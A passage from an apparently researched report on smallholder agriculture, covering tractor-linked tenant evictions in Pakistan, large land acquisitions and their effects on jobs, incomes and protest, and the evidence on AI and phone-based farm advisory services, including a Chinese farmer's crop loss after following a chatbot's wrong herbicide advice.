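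Osmani offers another explanation for the decline of tenancy, which is that landlords feared laws promising tenants stronger rights and took back their land before the laws took effect. In Sri Lanka, landlords evicted tenants no less in the wet zone, which had few tractors, than in the dry zone, which had many. Most evictions in the Indian states of Punjab and Haryana also came before the new seeds. This is good evidence that tractors were not the only cause, and comparing tenancy in two different decades cannot separate the causes.

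Osmani accepts that tractors could lead to eviction, but he wrote in 1993 that there was no firm evidence of this happening on any significant scale in South Asia. His evidence on tenancy comes from India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, and the findings from Pakistan are hard to reconcile with such a strong claim. Borrowers there took back land they had rented out, and Ahmad's count links evictions on individual farms to particular tractor purchases. A landlord who already meant to evict his tenants might have bought a tractor for that purpose, so the order of events does not prove that the tractor was the original cause. Even then, a subsidised loan would have made his plan cheaper.

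Tenants who kept their tenancies could also miss out on new technology. According to Kaneda, 63 percent of farms in the province of Sind were purely tenant farms in 1972, compared with 28 percent in the Punjab. In the Punjab, farms of up to three hectares had about as many tubewells per hectare as farms of 20 to 60 hectares. In Sind, the smaller farms had less than a tenth as many per hectare as the larger ones. Kaneda attributes this to tenants' insecurity and poor access to credit, though the provinces also differed in other ways.

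### Large farmers who rent from small ones

After tractors spread in Indian Punjab and Haryana, it became common for large and middle-sized farmers to rent land from small owners to make fuller use of their machines. Economists call this arrangement, in which the tenant is richer than the landlord, reverse tenancy. Osmani considers it, more than eviction, the change there that can clearly be attributed to machines.

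A small owner may gain from reverse tenancy, in which she rents her land to a larger farmer. Suppose she makes 40 a season from two acres, and a neighbour with a half-idle tractor offers 45 in rent. She gains 5, keeps her land, and can earn wages in the time she used to spend on the crop. A landless family that could have paid only 40 loses its chance to rent the plot. Reverse tenancy can therefore help small owners while closing off one of the few ways for a labourer to become a farmer. Pakistani borrowers may have rented some of their additional land from small owners in this way.

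Renting has continued to grow in Indian Punjab. According to *Agricultural Tenancy in Contemporary Punjab*, the share of farmland that households rented rose from 15 percent in 2002–03 to 25 percent in 2012–13, while tenants rose from 14 to 20 percent of farming households. Rented land grew faster than the number of tenants, so the typical tenant was probably renting a larger area relative to other farms. This would be expected if machine owners were doing much of the renting. However, official surveys tend to miss informal tenancies, which are likely to be the smallest.

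### After the evaluation

The World Bank's findings did not slow the spread of tractors in Pakistan. Lockwood reports that tractor imports averaged 4,040 a year between 1966 and 1975 and then rose to about 15,000. The new machines were more powerful, mostly 47 to 66 horsepower.

Graduate students at the University of Agriculture in Faisalabad (formerly Lyallpur) surveyed Punjab farms in 1978–79. Their results broadly agreed with the 1975 evaluation that owners earned good returns, tenants lost land and landless families lost work. This agreement matters because the second survey came after nearly a decade of further change.

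The students also found that more owners were hiring their tractors out. Small and medium-sized tractor farms supplied most of this service, mainly to other medium-sized farms. Hiring out let owners use spare capacity without taking over more land, but by then many tenants had lost their land. Later lenders tried to redirect the Agricultural Development Bank's credit, as in IFAD's *Small Farmers Credit Project* for small farmers, tenants and landless labourers.

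## Who gained and lost from large land deals

Pakistan's tractor owners each expanded by a few dozen acres, mostly at the expense of tenants and neighbours. After food prices jumped in 2007 and 2008, companies began acquiring thousands of hectares at a time, often by leasing land from a government or chief while other people were still using it. Biofuel rules in richer countries had raised demand for crops such as sugar cane, and the financial crisis had left investors looking for assets that would hold their value. Many governments welcomed the investors because, like Collier and Dercon, they expected large commercial farms to bring capital and paid work to places that had little of either.

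### Counting the deals

Most of what researchers know about the scale of the global land rush comes from the Land Matrix, a database that research institutes and civil-society groups set up in 2009. It records sales, leases and concessions of at least 200 hectares in low- and middle-income countries since 2000. *Taking stock of the global land rush* (Lay, Anseeuw and colleagues, 2021) counted 1,560 concluded farm deals by foreign investors in the database as of August 2020. These deals covered 30 million hectares, about the area of Italy. The total grew fastest between 2006 and 2013, and investors added only about 3 million hectares after that.

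The Land Matrix counts a deal as concluded if there is a credible report of a signed contract or an oral agreement, whether or not farming has begun. By 2020 investors had put between 8 and 21 million hectares into production. The range is wide because many records do not give the area farmed. About half the deals for jatropha had failed. Promoters had expected this oil-bearing shrub to thrive on dry, poor land. Investors can keep their rights to land even after a deal fails. In Ghana, they still held the leases on most abandoned biofuel projects, although villagers had gone back to farming much of the land.

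The count also misses deals. It depends on what journalists, campaigners and researchers find out, so it is weakest where there are few of them or where governments are secretive. Lay and colleagues suspect large gaps in India, China and all of Central Asia. They left domestic investors out of their analysis because the records were too patchy. It is not always clear who the foreign investors are either, since many register in places such as Cyprus and the British Virgin Islands. The true total is probably higher, and comparisons between countries partly reflect where the Land Matrix has good contacts.

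### The people already on the land

Governments and investors often described the land as idle. In about 40 percent of the deals with information on earlier use, smallholders, herders or shifting cultivators were using or had previously used at least some of the land. Lay and colleagues found reports of displacement in 82 deals. In one of them, a palm oil company's purchase of 3,000 hectares in Colombia displaced 123 families who had a legal claim to the land.

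The 82 deals with recorded displacement would be about 5 percent of the total, but that is a minimum because most records have no information on displacement. Just over 250 deals have records on consultation. Communities gave free, prior and informed consent in only 15 percent of these, and in almost 45 percent nobody consulted them at all. Investors promised compensation in 90 deals, and the database records payment in 27.

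These percentages could make the deals look worse than they were, since journalists and campaigners have more reason to investigate a deal that has gone wrong. But a fuller count from Laos found that only 52 of 152 villages that had lost land received any money.

Some companies treated local communities much better than others. In Gabon, the palm oil company Olam obtained the community's consent, compensated individuals, built or repaired 14 schools and drilled 60 wells. In Cameroon, SG Sustainable Oils offered a contract signed by village chiefs as proof of consultation, although the chiefs had not understood it. People in one Nigerian community learned of a planned sugar estate when surveyors arrived on their land. They went to court and in 2017 won an order stopping the company from taking more land.

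### Jobs gained and jobs lost

Investors nearly always promised jobs. Lay and colleagues estimated how many the deals could create by multiplying each deal's area by the typical number of workers per hectare for its crop. Even if investors farmed every hectare, the deals would employ less than 0.5 percent of the workforce in most countries. The share would be higher in some thinly populated countries, such as Gabon and Laos, and in Ghana and Sierra Leone, which have attracted many investors for their size.

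That estimate leaves out the work people were already doing on the land. Nolte and Ostermeier (2017), in *Labour Market Effects of Large-Scale Agricultural Investment*, subtract it:

net change in jobs = hectares × (workers per hectare on the new farm − workers per hectare before)

The result depends on the crop, how mechanized the work is and how people used the land before. The table shows this for a hypothetical estate of 1,000 hectares. Its assumptions are 1.26 workers per hectare for smallholder farming, the median in Nolte and Ostermeier's data, and 0.03 for forestry. The figures for the new crops come from studies cited by Lay and colleagues.

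| New crop | Jobs on the estate | Net change on smallholders' land | Net change on forestry land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soya, highly mechanised (Brazil) | 10 | −1,250 | −20 |
| Soya, partly mechanised (India) | 140 | −1,120 | +110 |
| Sugar cane, cut by machine | 150 | −1,110 | +120 |
| Sugar cane, cut by hand | 700 | −560 | +670 |

An investor who grows hand-cut cane can therefore truthfully promise 700 jobs and still leave the district with 560 fewer jobs than before. Very few crops employ more people per hectare than small farms do. Roses are one, with about 17 permanent jobs per hectare in growing and processing, but rose farms cover little land.

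Nolte and Ostermeier found that smallholders had farmed about a third of the land in the deals they studied. Another 44 percent had belonged to large farms, where a new owner would not displace small farmers. On three-quarters of the total area, investors planned to grow crops that need few workers. Nolte and Ostermeier could compare jobs before and after the deals on former smallholder land in five African countries.

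| Country | Deals | Smallholder jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 43 | 316,000 | 148,000 | −53% |
| Kenya | 6 | 329,000 | 84,000 | −74% |
| Nigeria | 32 | 415,000 | 175,000 | −58% |
| Tanzania | 10 | 50,000 | 39,000 | −22% |
| Uganda | 8 | 34,000 | 14,000 | −58% |

These figures are estimates of potential jobs, not counts of people hired or evicted. Nolte and Ostermeier assume that investors farm all the land they acquire, though investors rarely do, and that smallholders had been cultivating all of it too. The second assumption exaggerates the jobs lost where farmers leave fields fallow for years between crops. They also count seasonal estate workers as full-time, which exaggerates the jobs gained. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size, because in Kenya the jobs gained would equal the jobs lost only if three-quarters of the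 estimated smallholder jobs had never existed.

The net job loss is never more than 1.6 percent of a country's farm employment. That is small nationally, but the loss is concentrated in the few districts where the deals are.

Nolte and Ostermeier found net job gains where investors grew labour-intensive crops and contracted small farmers to grow part of the harvest. Jobs on such land rose by 24 percent in Tanzania and by 16 percent in Ethiopia, though the Ethiopian gain was only 71 jobs.

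The quality of the jobs varied as much as their number. Around Nanyuki in Kenya, where investors grow roses and vegetables, 82 percent of the workers were permanent, but they earned about 320 shillings a day, compared with 420 at other local employers. On a maize estate in southern Madagascar, 79 percent of the workers were temporary, but the pay was about twice what they could earn elsewhere.

### What small neighbours learned

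Supporters of the deals also argued that small farmers nearby would copy the large farm's methods and buy from its suppliers. Ali, Deininger and Harris (2018) tested this in Ethiopia in *Does large farm establishment create benefits for neighboring smallholders?*, combining a census of large farms with yearly surveys of at least 28,000 small farmers. Between 2004 and 2014 the average distance from a surveyed community to the nearest large farm fell from 78 kilometres to 41, so they could check whether a community's farming changed when a large farm opened nearby. This limits selection bias.

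The benefits were small. The spread of large farms raised the share of maize growers using fertiliser by less than one percentage point. Being 2 kilometres from a large farm instead of 40 would add another 4.6 points, so the effect was largely confined to close neighbours. Maize and wheat yields improved somewhat near large farms growing the same crop, but sorghum and teff yields did not. Large farms had no detectable effect on paid work, even close by, which is unsurprising because they employed about one permanent worker for every 55 hectares.

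Small farmers had little to learn from commercial farms about growing teff, Ethiopia's staple grain. They harvested about 1.4 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.8 on commercial farms. Large farmers estimated that 55 percent of the land they had received was unused, mostly because they lacked technology or labour. Collier and Dercon had expected commercial farms to be better at finding both. The study excludes flower farms, which employ many more people, and farms under 50 hectares. It measures farming practices and paid work, but not household income or the losses of anyone who had to leave. According to Ali and colleagues, about 30 percent of the large farms were on previously used land.

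*Quantifying Spillover Effects from Large Land-based Investment* (Deininger and Xia, 2016) used the same kind of comparison in Mozambique. Small farmers near new large farms adopted more new practices and had better access to inputs, but their yields did not rise significantly and they sold no more of their crops. They also felt worse off than before. An earlier version of the work, *Quantifying Spillover Effects from Large Farm Establishments* (Deininger, Xia and colleagues, 2015), found no increase in borrowing or in work outside farming either. It is hard to tell why the farmers felt worse off. They may have lost grazing land or firewood that a crop survey does not record, or compared themselves with a richer newcomer.

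Zambia had a better result. Maize yields on small farms rose by about 20 percent in areas where large farms had opened, according to a study cited by Lay and colleagues, but farms smaller than 1.4 hectares showed no such gain.

Indonesian palm oil is the main success. Smallholders quickly took up the crop after plantations introduced it, and they now farm more than 40 percent of the country's oil palm area. Large farms have little advantage over small ones in growing oil palm, because growers still do most of the work by hand. Farmers have to sell the fruit within two days, and plantations need a steady supply for their mills, so both have a reason to trade. Lay and colleagues credit the sector with lifting millions of Indonesians out of poverty.

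Even in Indonesia, the gains were uneven. Migrants who joined the contract schemes received land titles, while many existing communities still depended on less secure customary rights. Much of the new palm land had been forest, so fewer farmers were evicted, but people who lived from the forest lost a source of food and income. An African government that leases out crowded farmland for mechanised grain should not expect the same results.

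### Sierra Leone's sugar estate

Addax Bioenergy's Makeni project was supposed to show that a large land deal could be done responsibly. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) described it as the largest agricultural investment ever in Sierra Leone. Addax planned a sugar cane estate of roughly 10,000 hectares and a distillery to turn the cane into ethanol. According to SEI's *Agricultural investment and rural transformation*, the company wanted the project to be "a benchmark" for others.

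The best evidence on what happened comes from Hofman, Mokuwa and colleagues (2020), in *Local Economy effects of Large-Scale Agricultural Investments*. They do not name the company, but the crop, place, date and lenders all fit Addax. They report that ten Western development banks funded the project, while SIANI, a Swedish agricultural network, mentions six development finance institutions. The counts may differ because some lenders joined later or lent indirectly. Because so much public money supported it, the estate had to serve as a development project as well as a business.

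In 2010 the company leased 24,000 hectares for 49 years. It paid $12.36 per hectare a year, of which $7.91 went to landowners and the rest to chiefs and other local elites. A family that leased out five hectares would have received about $40 a year. The company also opened a clinic, ran farm training and paid for the fruit and other tree crops it destroyed. By 2014 it employed 3,500 people, half of them on fixed-term contracts, and was leasing land from 52 villages, which had given up between 10 and 60 percent of their land.

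Hofman and colleagues had a survey from before the estate existed, which most studies of land deals lack. Researchers from the University of Cape Town had interviewed all 4,233 households in 78 villages in 2010, at the company's request. The company then leased land in 41 of the villages. It passed over the others mainly because they were too far from the Rokel river to irrigate cane. Small farmers there rely on rain, so distance from the river should not have mattered much to their harvests. This made the villages it passed over a reasonable comparison group.

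Later surveys in 2012 and 2015 showed that average incomes in the villages that leased out land had fallen substantially relative to those in the other villages. The drop was about 0.4 standard deviations, which does not convert easily into money. Lay and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, put it at about 10 percent.

The cause seems to have been a shortage of labour. The estate needed most of its workers between February and April, just when villagers clear and plant their own fields. Wages rose, so farmers who hired help had to pay more or plant less. The effect was weaker further from the estate, which fits this explanation. Households with a member working for the company made up for the loss with wages, and their incomes and possessions increased, so inequality within the villages rose.

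The estate hurt many small farmers partly by creating jobs at the time of year when their own farms needed labour. This differs from the usual complaint that large farms create too few jobs. Labourers who would otherwise have worked for a neighbour probably gained from the higher wages.

Bottazzi and colleagues had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the same estate's effect on incomes. They compared 592 people in villages that had leased out land with 290 in villages that had not, and found higher incomes in the leasing villages. But they had no figures from before 2010, when households in the villages that later leased land already had cash incomes of about $36 a month, against $13 in the others. If those incomes later changed to $30 and $18, a survey done only afterwards would show the leasing villages $12 ahead. But their incomes would have fallen by $6 while the others' rose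 by $5, so the estate would appear to have cost them $11 a month.

Hofman and colleagues' finding is therefore more convincing, but it has weaknesses. If 2010 was an unusually good year in the villages that leased land, their incomes would have fallen back anyway. The researchers used satellite images to show that forest loss had followed similar trends in both groups before the project, but income trends may still have differed. They could match only 628 people between 2010 and 2015, and their income figures exclude food that families grew and ate.

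Other reports on the estate mostly criticised how it began, and many described politicians and local elites pushing the project through with superficial consultation. According to research that Lay and colleagues cite, landowners gained firmer rights when a sugar project in Sierra Leone registered village land, but this made access harder for women, young people and migrants who had farmed the land without owning it. A development bank's approval evidently did not prevent these problems.

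Development money has also backed estates where small farmers grew more of the crop. In Papua New Guinea, the World Bank and the Australian government were among the earlier investors in large farm projects, and public investors there often supported schemes that bought half their produce from smallholders. Private companies became more prominent from the late 2000s, and many made quick profits from logging, which employs few people. Public and private investors may have chosen different land, so public ownership may not explain the difference.

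### Protest and the role of local elites

Income surveys cannot show whether people thought a deal was fair. *The Dispossessed* (Dries, 2026) examines protests and riots within 50 kilometres of land deals in 38 African countries. It compares 1,107 deals that went ahead with 284 that collapsed for reasons such as lack of finance or a refused licence. Investors had wanted both kinds of site, so the comparison avoids much of the bias that comes from their preference for good land near roads. The study excludes 67 deals that failed because of local resistance, since they would have made the comparison sites unusually prone to unrest.

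Sites where deals went ahead had about 1.5 more protests or riots a year than they otherwise would have had, an increase of 158 percent over the average of 0.94 before the deals. The increase lasted at least a decade. When Dries accounted for similarities between nearby sites, the margin of error roughly tripled, giving a plausible range of about 0.3 to 2.7 extra events a year.

Sites where a deal went ahead already had more protests than the others, averaging 0.70 a year in the five years before a deal compared with 0.24. This is a concern because if protests had tripled everywhere for unrelated reasons, the first group would have gained 1.40 a year and the second only 0.48, and the gap would look like an effect of the deals. Dries's second test makes this less likely to explain the whole result. He compared sites with others where deals went ahead five to ten years later, and found an increase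 of 1.36.

Protest rose most clearly after domestic investors acquired land, especially to grow food crops. In a separate comparison, the increase was largest on land that had belonged to communities. Dries suggests that well-connected local businesspeople and officials know which chiefs and administrators to approach, and that foreign companies face more scrutiny from lenders and campaigners. People living near the acquired land lost trust in traditional leaders, whom they may have blamed for giving it up.

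This makes the omission of domestic deals from Lay and colleagues' analysis more serious. In Ethiopia, Ethiopians or joint ventures received 95 percent of the land transferred to commercial farms by 2014. People debating foreign "land grabs" can easily overlook these deals.

Few researchers have asked directly whether land deals make ownership more unequal. *Understanding the relationship between large-scale land acquisitions and land inequality* (Muder, Luckmann and Nolte, 2026) reviewed 142 papers on Africa. Those that measured changes in landholdings, farm size or access to common land often found that deals had reinforced or worsened existing inequality. Most of the evidence concerned particular places, so it supports a warning but not an estimate of the average effect.

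### Why researchers reach different answers

Case studies tend to describe dispossession, while statistical studies of whole regions tend to find small effects, some of them positive. Both can be right about the same deal. Suppose an estate takes land from 100 of the 5,000 households in a district, and each of them loses $400 a year. The other 4,900 gain $10 each from better roads and cheaper fertiliser. The average household is then $1.80 better off, which a survey would probably report as no effect. If the 100 families have moved away and the survey misses them, it will show an average gain of $10. A researcher who spends a year with the 100 families will describe the severe harm of losing their land and income.

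Case studies and regional studies also differ in the places they cover. Researchers, like reporters, are drawn to conflict, so published case studies probably include too many bad deals. Regional studies also cover ordinary deals, but they are limited to data from national surveys, which cover fertiliser and yields more often than lost grazing.

Liao and Agrawal (2025), in *Divergent outcomes of large-scale land transactions in Ethiopia*, compared the economic, social and environmental results of 24 deals together. They sorted the deals into four groups (synergy, tradeoff, struggle and failure) and found that outcomes varied much more than the gloomy conclusions of much of the earlier research suggested. Because they picked the deals for their variety, the sample cannot show what share of Ethiopian deals turned out well. But outcomes differed enough that an average, or a single notorious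 case, is a poor guide to how the next deal will turn out.

### Land for carbon offsets

Investors now also acquire land to produce carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their emissions. Land Matrix's *Large-scale land acquisitions for carbon offsetting* (2025) lists 183 concluded deals covering 8.8 million hectares, nearly a third as much land as the foreign farm deals. The average carbon deal covers about 48,000 hectares, two and a half times the average farm deal. Brazil, the Republic of the Congo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each have more than a million hectares under these deals.

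Most of this land, about 7 million hectares, is in projects that earn credits by preventing deforestation. These projects suit remote forests, where bad roads and distance had until recently partly protected inhabitants from investors. Farm investors need some workers, but projects that leave trees standing need very few, so local people depend mainly on a share of the revenue from credits. The main carbon standards have only weak requirements for consent, and many give no clear guidance on sharing revenue, so developers largely decide how much the people who used the forest receive.

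## What AI advice has done for small farmers

Advice delivered by phone takes up no land, so it threatens smallholders far less directly than a sugar estate does. How much it helps them is less certain. The best trials found gains of a few percent, and they tested advice written by people rather than AI. Developers and lenders report much larger gains from AI, but mostly from comparisons that cannot separate the effect of the advice from differences between farmers who seek it out and those who don't.

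### From a spoken question to an answer

Between late 2023 and early 2025, companies, charities and research institutes built five trial AI advisory services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar with funding from the Gates Foundation. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who phones one of these services and asks in Swahili when to plant.

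1. A speech-recognition model turns her recording into written Swahili.
2. A translation model turns the Swahili into English, the language in which most of the services work.
3. The software classifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, and requests a forecast from an outside supplier.
4. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, searches a library of vetted farming documents and finds planting advice for beans in Kenya.
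5. The model writes an answer based on that advice and the forecast.
6. The translation model turns the answer into Swahili, and a synthetic voice reads it to her five to eight seconds after she asked.

*World Development Report 2026* describes a fuller version of AI advice that also uses satellite images, soil data, market prices and a profile of the farmer drawn partly from government registries, so the answer can fit her own plot. Older farm apps could also predict yields or suggest sowing dates, but they mostly filled in templates, and a farmer who did not understand the answer could not ask for a simpler one.

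The search in step 4 is the main protection against bad advice. Without it, a language model writes whatever seems plausible from its training text, which may describe farms on another continent. Advice that is sound in Kenya's Rift Valley could do harm in Bihar. According to the World Bank, MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot run by the Indian state of Maharashtra, searches material from research institutes and the agriculture department and shows farmers the source of each answer. But somebody has to collect, check and update such material, which Collis and colleagues found laborious.

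Mistakes can occur in recognising speech, translating, searching or writing the answer. If each step went right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would go right for only about 81 percent of questions. Farmers who speak languages with few recordings or no standard spelling will probably get worse service, because speech and translation models handle those languages badly. FarmerChat, a chatbot run by the non-profit Digital Green, successfully answered 75 percent of farmers' questions in its first five months, according to the World Bank's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Transformation*. That figure does not show how many farmers harvested more.

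### The trial in Odisha

*World Development Report 2026* supports its case for AI advice with a randomised trial in Odisha, in eastern India, where the benefits were between 9 and 15 times the cost. The service, Ama Krushi, added AI after the trial. According to *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), it sent farmers weekly voice messages during the trial. Farmers could also record a question on a hotline and get a recorded reply from a local agronomist within a few days. Only 4 percent of them asked a question in the first season, so the trial provides very little evidence about conversations with a chatbot.

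The researchers recruited 13,675 rice farmers and offered the service to a random half. They then surveyed the first 5,204 recruits over two seasons. On average, the service raised yields by 1.7 percent and harvests by 4.1 percent. Satellite estimates for the whole sample also showed a small rise in yields in the first year but none in the second. The second-year estimates are less reliable because farmers had changed which parts of their plots they planted.

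The advice helped most in bad weather. Where heavy rain submerged fields in the first year, harvests were 9 percent larger with the service. Where rain was scarce in the second year, farmers with the service were 21 percent less likely to lose more than half their rice. It made almost no difference where rivers flooded, probably because no advice could have saved those crops.

A return of ten times the cost amounts to about $2 a farmer, because the service costs so little per person. In the researchers' long-run scenario, it costs about $1 million a year and reaches more than 5 million farmers, or roughly 20 cents each. The first group of farmers had made an average profit of $137 on their rice in the season before the trial, so a $2 gain is about 1.5 percent of that profit.

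Even the $2 is an average of very unequal gains. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* explains that the range of 9 to 15 counts only benefits in areas with excess rain. In a typical year, such areas contain 6 percent of Odisha's farmers. If all the benefit goes to them, they gain about $33 each and the other 94 percent gain nothing. The estimate probably undercounts the total benefit because it leaves out help with drought, and it depends on profit data from a single season. When Cole and colleagues instead used the average effect on profits across all the farmers, the margin of error ranged from large losses to large gains.

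Two of the four researchers work for Precision Development, the non-profit that built Ama Krushi, and a third is an unpaid member of its board. They registered their main analyses before collecting the follow-up data, which limited their freedom to choose flattering results. Their findings also fit earlier work fairly well. They cite a review of seven digital advice programmes in Asia and Africa that found an average yield gain of 4 percent. Cole and Fernando studied the Gujarat service on which Ama Krushi was modelled in *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice* (2020). Cotton farmers there trusted the advice and bought the recommended inputs, but Cole and Fernando found no systematic evidence that yields or profits rose.

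A gain of a few percent is well worth 20 cents. But it is much smaller than the gain from good seeds in North Arcot, where small farms' rice yields rose by more than half in ten years, even if better weather explains part of that rise.

### Larger claims for AI

Reports on newer services describe gains closer to those from the seeds. The first three rows of the table come from *World Development Report 2026* and the World Bank's summary. The last row comes from Gakhar, Bharti and Sahoo, who describe a 2025 pilot by the International Rice Research Institute.

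| Service | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Agronomist, seven African countries | Yields 1.4 to 1.9 times as high | Neighbours who did not use it |
| Virtual Agronomist, early assessments | Profits 2.7 to 4.7 times as high | Profits before using it |
| NextGen Agroadvisory, wheat in Ethiopia | Yields up to 38% higher | Apparently, standard fertiliser advice |
| PaddyMitra, rice in Odisha | Net return of $561 a hectare instead of $448 | Farmers' usual practice |

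Virtual Agronomist covered 200,000 plots within a year of its launch. Farmers chose whether to use it, and *World Development Report 2026* warns that those who did may have been better managers, readier to take risks or better supplied with inputs. If a user harvests 3 tonnes and a neighbour without the app harvests 2, the user's yield is 1.5 times as high. But if she was already harvesting 2.7 tonnes before she had the app, it can have added at most 11 percent. The comparison of profits avoids this problem, but its result could also reflect changes in rain and crop prices from one year to the next.

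The Ethiopian result comes from a CGIAR tool that replaced a standard fertiliser recommendation with one for each plot. *World Development Report 2026* gives the gain as 38 percent and calls it the clearest illustration of what farm-level advice can do. The World Bank's own summary puts it at "up to" 38 percent, with up to $580 a hectare in extra profit, so 38 percent is a best result and the average may have been far lower. It is still quite plausible that plot-level advice beats a national recommendation by a useful margin, because the effect of fertiliser depends on the soil.

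PaddyMitra's users spent almost the same per hectare as other farmers and earned 25 percent more after costs. The result is promising, but it covers a single season and comes from the institute that developed the tool. It is also weak evidence for AI, because AI-enabled advice on nutrients and seed is due only in the next version.

### Monsoon forecasts

Forecasts have better experimental support. In *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues randomly divided 250 Indian villages into three groups. One received a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, another insurance, and the third neither. The forecast came about 40 days ahead, early enough for farmers to change crops, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. In tests on fifty years of past weather, it was right about 73 percent of the time.

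The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) reports that farmers who had expected a shorter season than the one forecast responded to the forecast by planting more land, adding new crops and spending 34 percent more before the harvest. Those who had been too hopeful cut back. Both responses can make a farmer better off, but labourers get more work when farmers plant more and less when they cut back. In Colombia, farmers who received forecasts and crop prices by text message spent less on labour, and some of that saving may have come out of hired workers' wages.

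AI has since made local forecasts cheaper to produce. In 2025, AI monsoon forecasts reached 38 million Indian farmers, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) reports that between 31 and 52 percent of farmers surveyed by phone in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar said they had adjusted their planting. The surveys had no comparison group and did not measure income, so they show that farmers used the forecasts but not whether they gained from them.

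EPIC India quotes savings of up to $560 per farmer from the forecasts in Telangana. That is about four times what the average farmer in the Odisha trial earned from a season's rice, so it is very unlikely to be typical of small farms.

### What trials of chatbots can tell us so far

Randomised trials of generative AI with farmers are under way. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes the largest registered in Kenya, which covers 600 villages in Nakuru County. The researchers are installing FarmerChat on farmers' phones in half of the villages and will compare yields and incomes over two seasons, up to March 2027. A second trial of FarmerChat, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers 317 villages and runs until the end of 2027. In Nigeria, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under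 Uncertainty* began in June 2026 in 240 maize-growing villages. All the farmers in that trial can use the AI adviser, so it is better suited to testing how to present advice than whether the advice is worth having.

Until these trials produce results, the closest evidence comes from Kenyan small businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random group of business owners an adviser that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer questions over WhatsApp. They detected no effect on the average business. Results improved by about 15 percent for owners who had been doing well before the trial and fell by about 8 percent for those who had been doing badly.

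The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed and how they carried it out. In a later summary, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues write that weaker owners acted on generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgement to filter them out. With the same free tool, changes of this size would raise a stronger owner's income from $200 a month to $230 and lower a weaker owner's from $100 to $92.

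Farmers may not all respond to advice in the same way. In Odisha, Cole and colleagues compared farmers whose yields had been below their local median with those above it. The weaker group planted more land and harvested more, while results for the stronger group were mixed. One plausible reason is that Ama Krushi gave its users fewer decisions to make. Agronomists chose a few practices, checked them against the season and repeated them in recorded messages, whereas a chatbot that offers eight ideas in reply to a vague question leaves the choice to the farmer. If that explains the difference, a service for struggling farmers should give fewer, firmer recommendations, and the trials now running should report results for weak and strong farmers separately.

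### Who in the village can use the advice

Government advisers have mostly served larger farms. Pethe cites research that found advisers were 22 times more likely to reach a large farmer than one with less than a hectare. Women and farmers in dry or remote areas also saw advisers less often. Even a mediocre phone advice service could therefore narrow the gap if farmers can use it.

Many small farmers who own a phone may still be unable to use digital advice. The United Nations Capital Development Fund (UNCDF) surveyed 389 small farmers in four regions of Ethiopia for a digital farming project. Its report, *Building the digital foundations for agricultural finance in Ethiopia* (2026), found that 79 percent owned a mobile phone but an estimated 65 percent lacked the skills to use digital tools effectively. If those figures hold more widely, a service that treats all phone owners as potential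 users would count more than twice as many people as can use it. Voice calls should help, because they require neither reading nor a smartphone. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes user tests in India and Kenya in which being able to speak to the service mattered most to farmers with little schooling.

Schooling still affects how much people get from a spoken answer. The research company 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 users of the trial services in Kenya and Bihar. A third found the information hard to understand, and farmers with less education were more likely to say so. Nearly a third of the users had a degree or other higher qualification, a far higher share than is typical of smallholders, so the services' high satisfaction scores may overstate how well they work for small farmers in general.

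The evidence on women is more encouraging. They made up 38 percent of the people in that survey and rated the services more highly than men did. In a survey of 1,374 farmers in Nigeria published by 60 Decibels, two in five had used a digital farming service in the 2023–24 season. Use did not differ significantly between men and women or between people with and without a smartphone, but it was higher among farmers under 35. Phone surveys and household surveys can miss how families share a phone, however. Most of the farmers in the Odisha trial were male heads of household, and only 40 percent were the sole owner and user of their main phone, so a weekly message about weeding may reach the husband when his wife does the weeding.

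Farmers who understand the advice still cannot follow it if it calls for something they cannot buy. Among users of the trial services who had not acted on the advice, half blamed a lack of money or difficulty getting inputs. Software could help a little by suggesting a cheaper remedy first, such as removing infested plants by hand, but it cannot make shops stock the right seed. In the Ethiopian survey, about 30 percent of farmers had not received their inputs on time, and a quarter complained of poor quality.

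### When the advice is wrong

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in the eastern Chinese city of Chuzhou, asked a chatbot how to get rid of the weeds and insects in his sesame. He had used it for more than a year, and although he doubted its answers at first, they proved good enough that he came to follow them completely. This time its advice included fomesafen, a weedkiller for soybeans. He sprayed about ten hectares, and by the next day the sesame was dying along with the weeds, according to *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

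There was a small-print warning above the chat that AI could make mistakes, but Wu told reporters he had never noticed it. The company's customer service promised to record his complaint and replied that the software had no knowledge base of its own and compiled its answers from public web pages.

Wu estimated his loss at about 150,000 yuan. The company offered no real compensation, and the dealer who sold him the chemicals said he had only supplied what Wu ordered, according to 新浪网's *安徽滁州67岁农户吴大伯听AI洒农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎，损失究竟谁承担？* (2026). This account is self-published and draws on other media, and nobody has audited the loss. The account argues that all three parties may share the blame, since Wu did not read the label or test the mixture on a corner of the field. To sue, Wu would have to pay for a lawyer and an expert assessment of the damage.

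Wu used a general chatbot, and a farm service that searched pesticide labels would probably have caught this error. A single case can't establish how often such errors happen, but it does show why average accuracy is a poor measure of safety. An adviser that earns a farmer $20 in each of 19 seasons and costs him $600 in the twentieth leaves him $220 poorer, although it was right 95 percent of the time. The long run of good answers also makes the bad one more dangerous, because the farmer stops checking.

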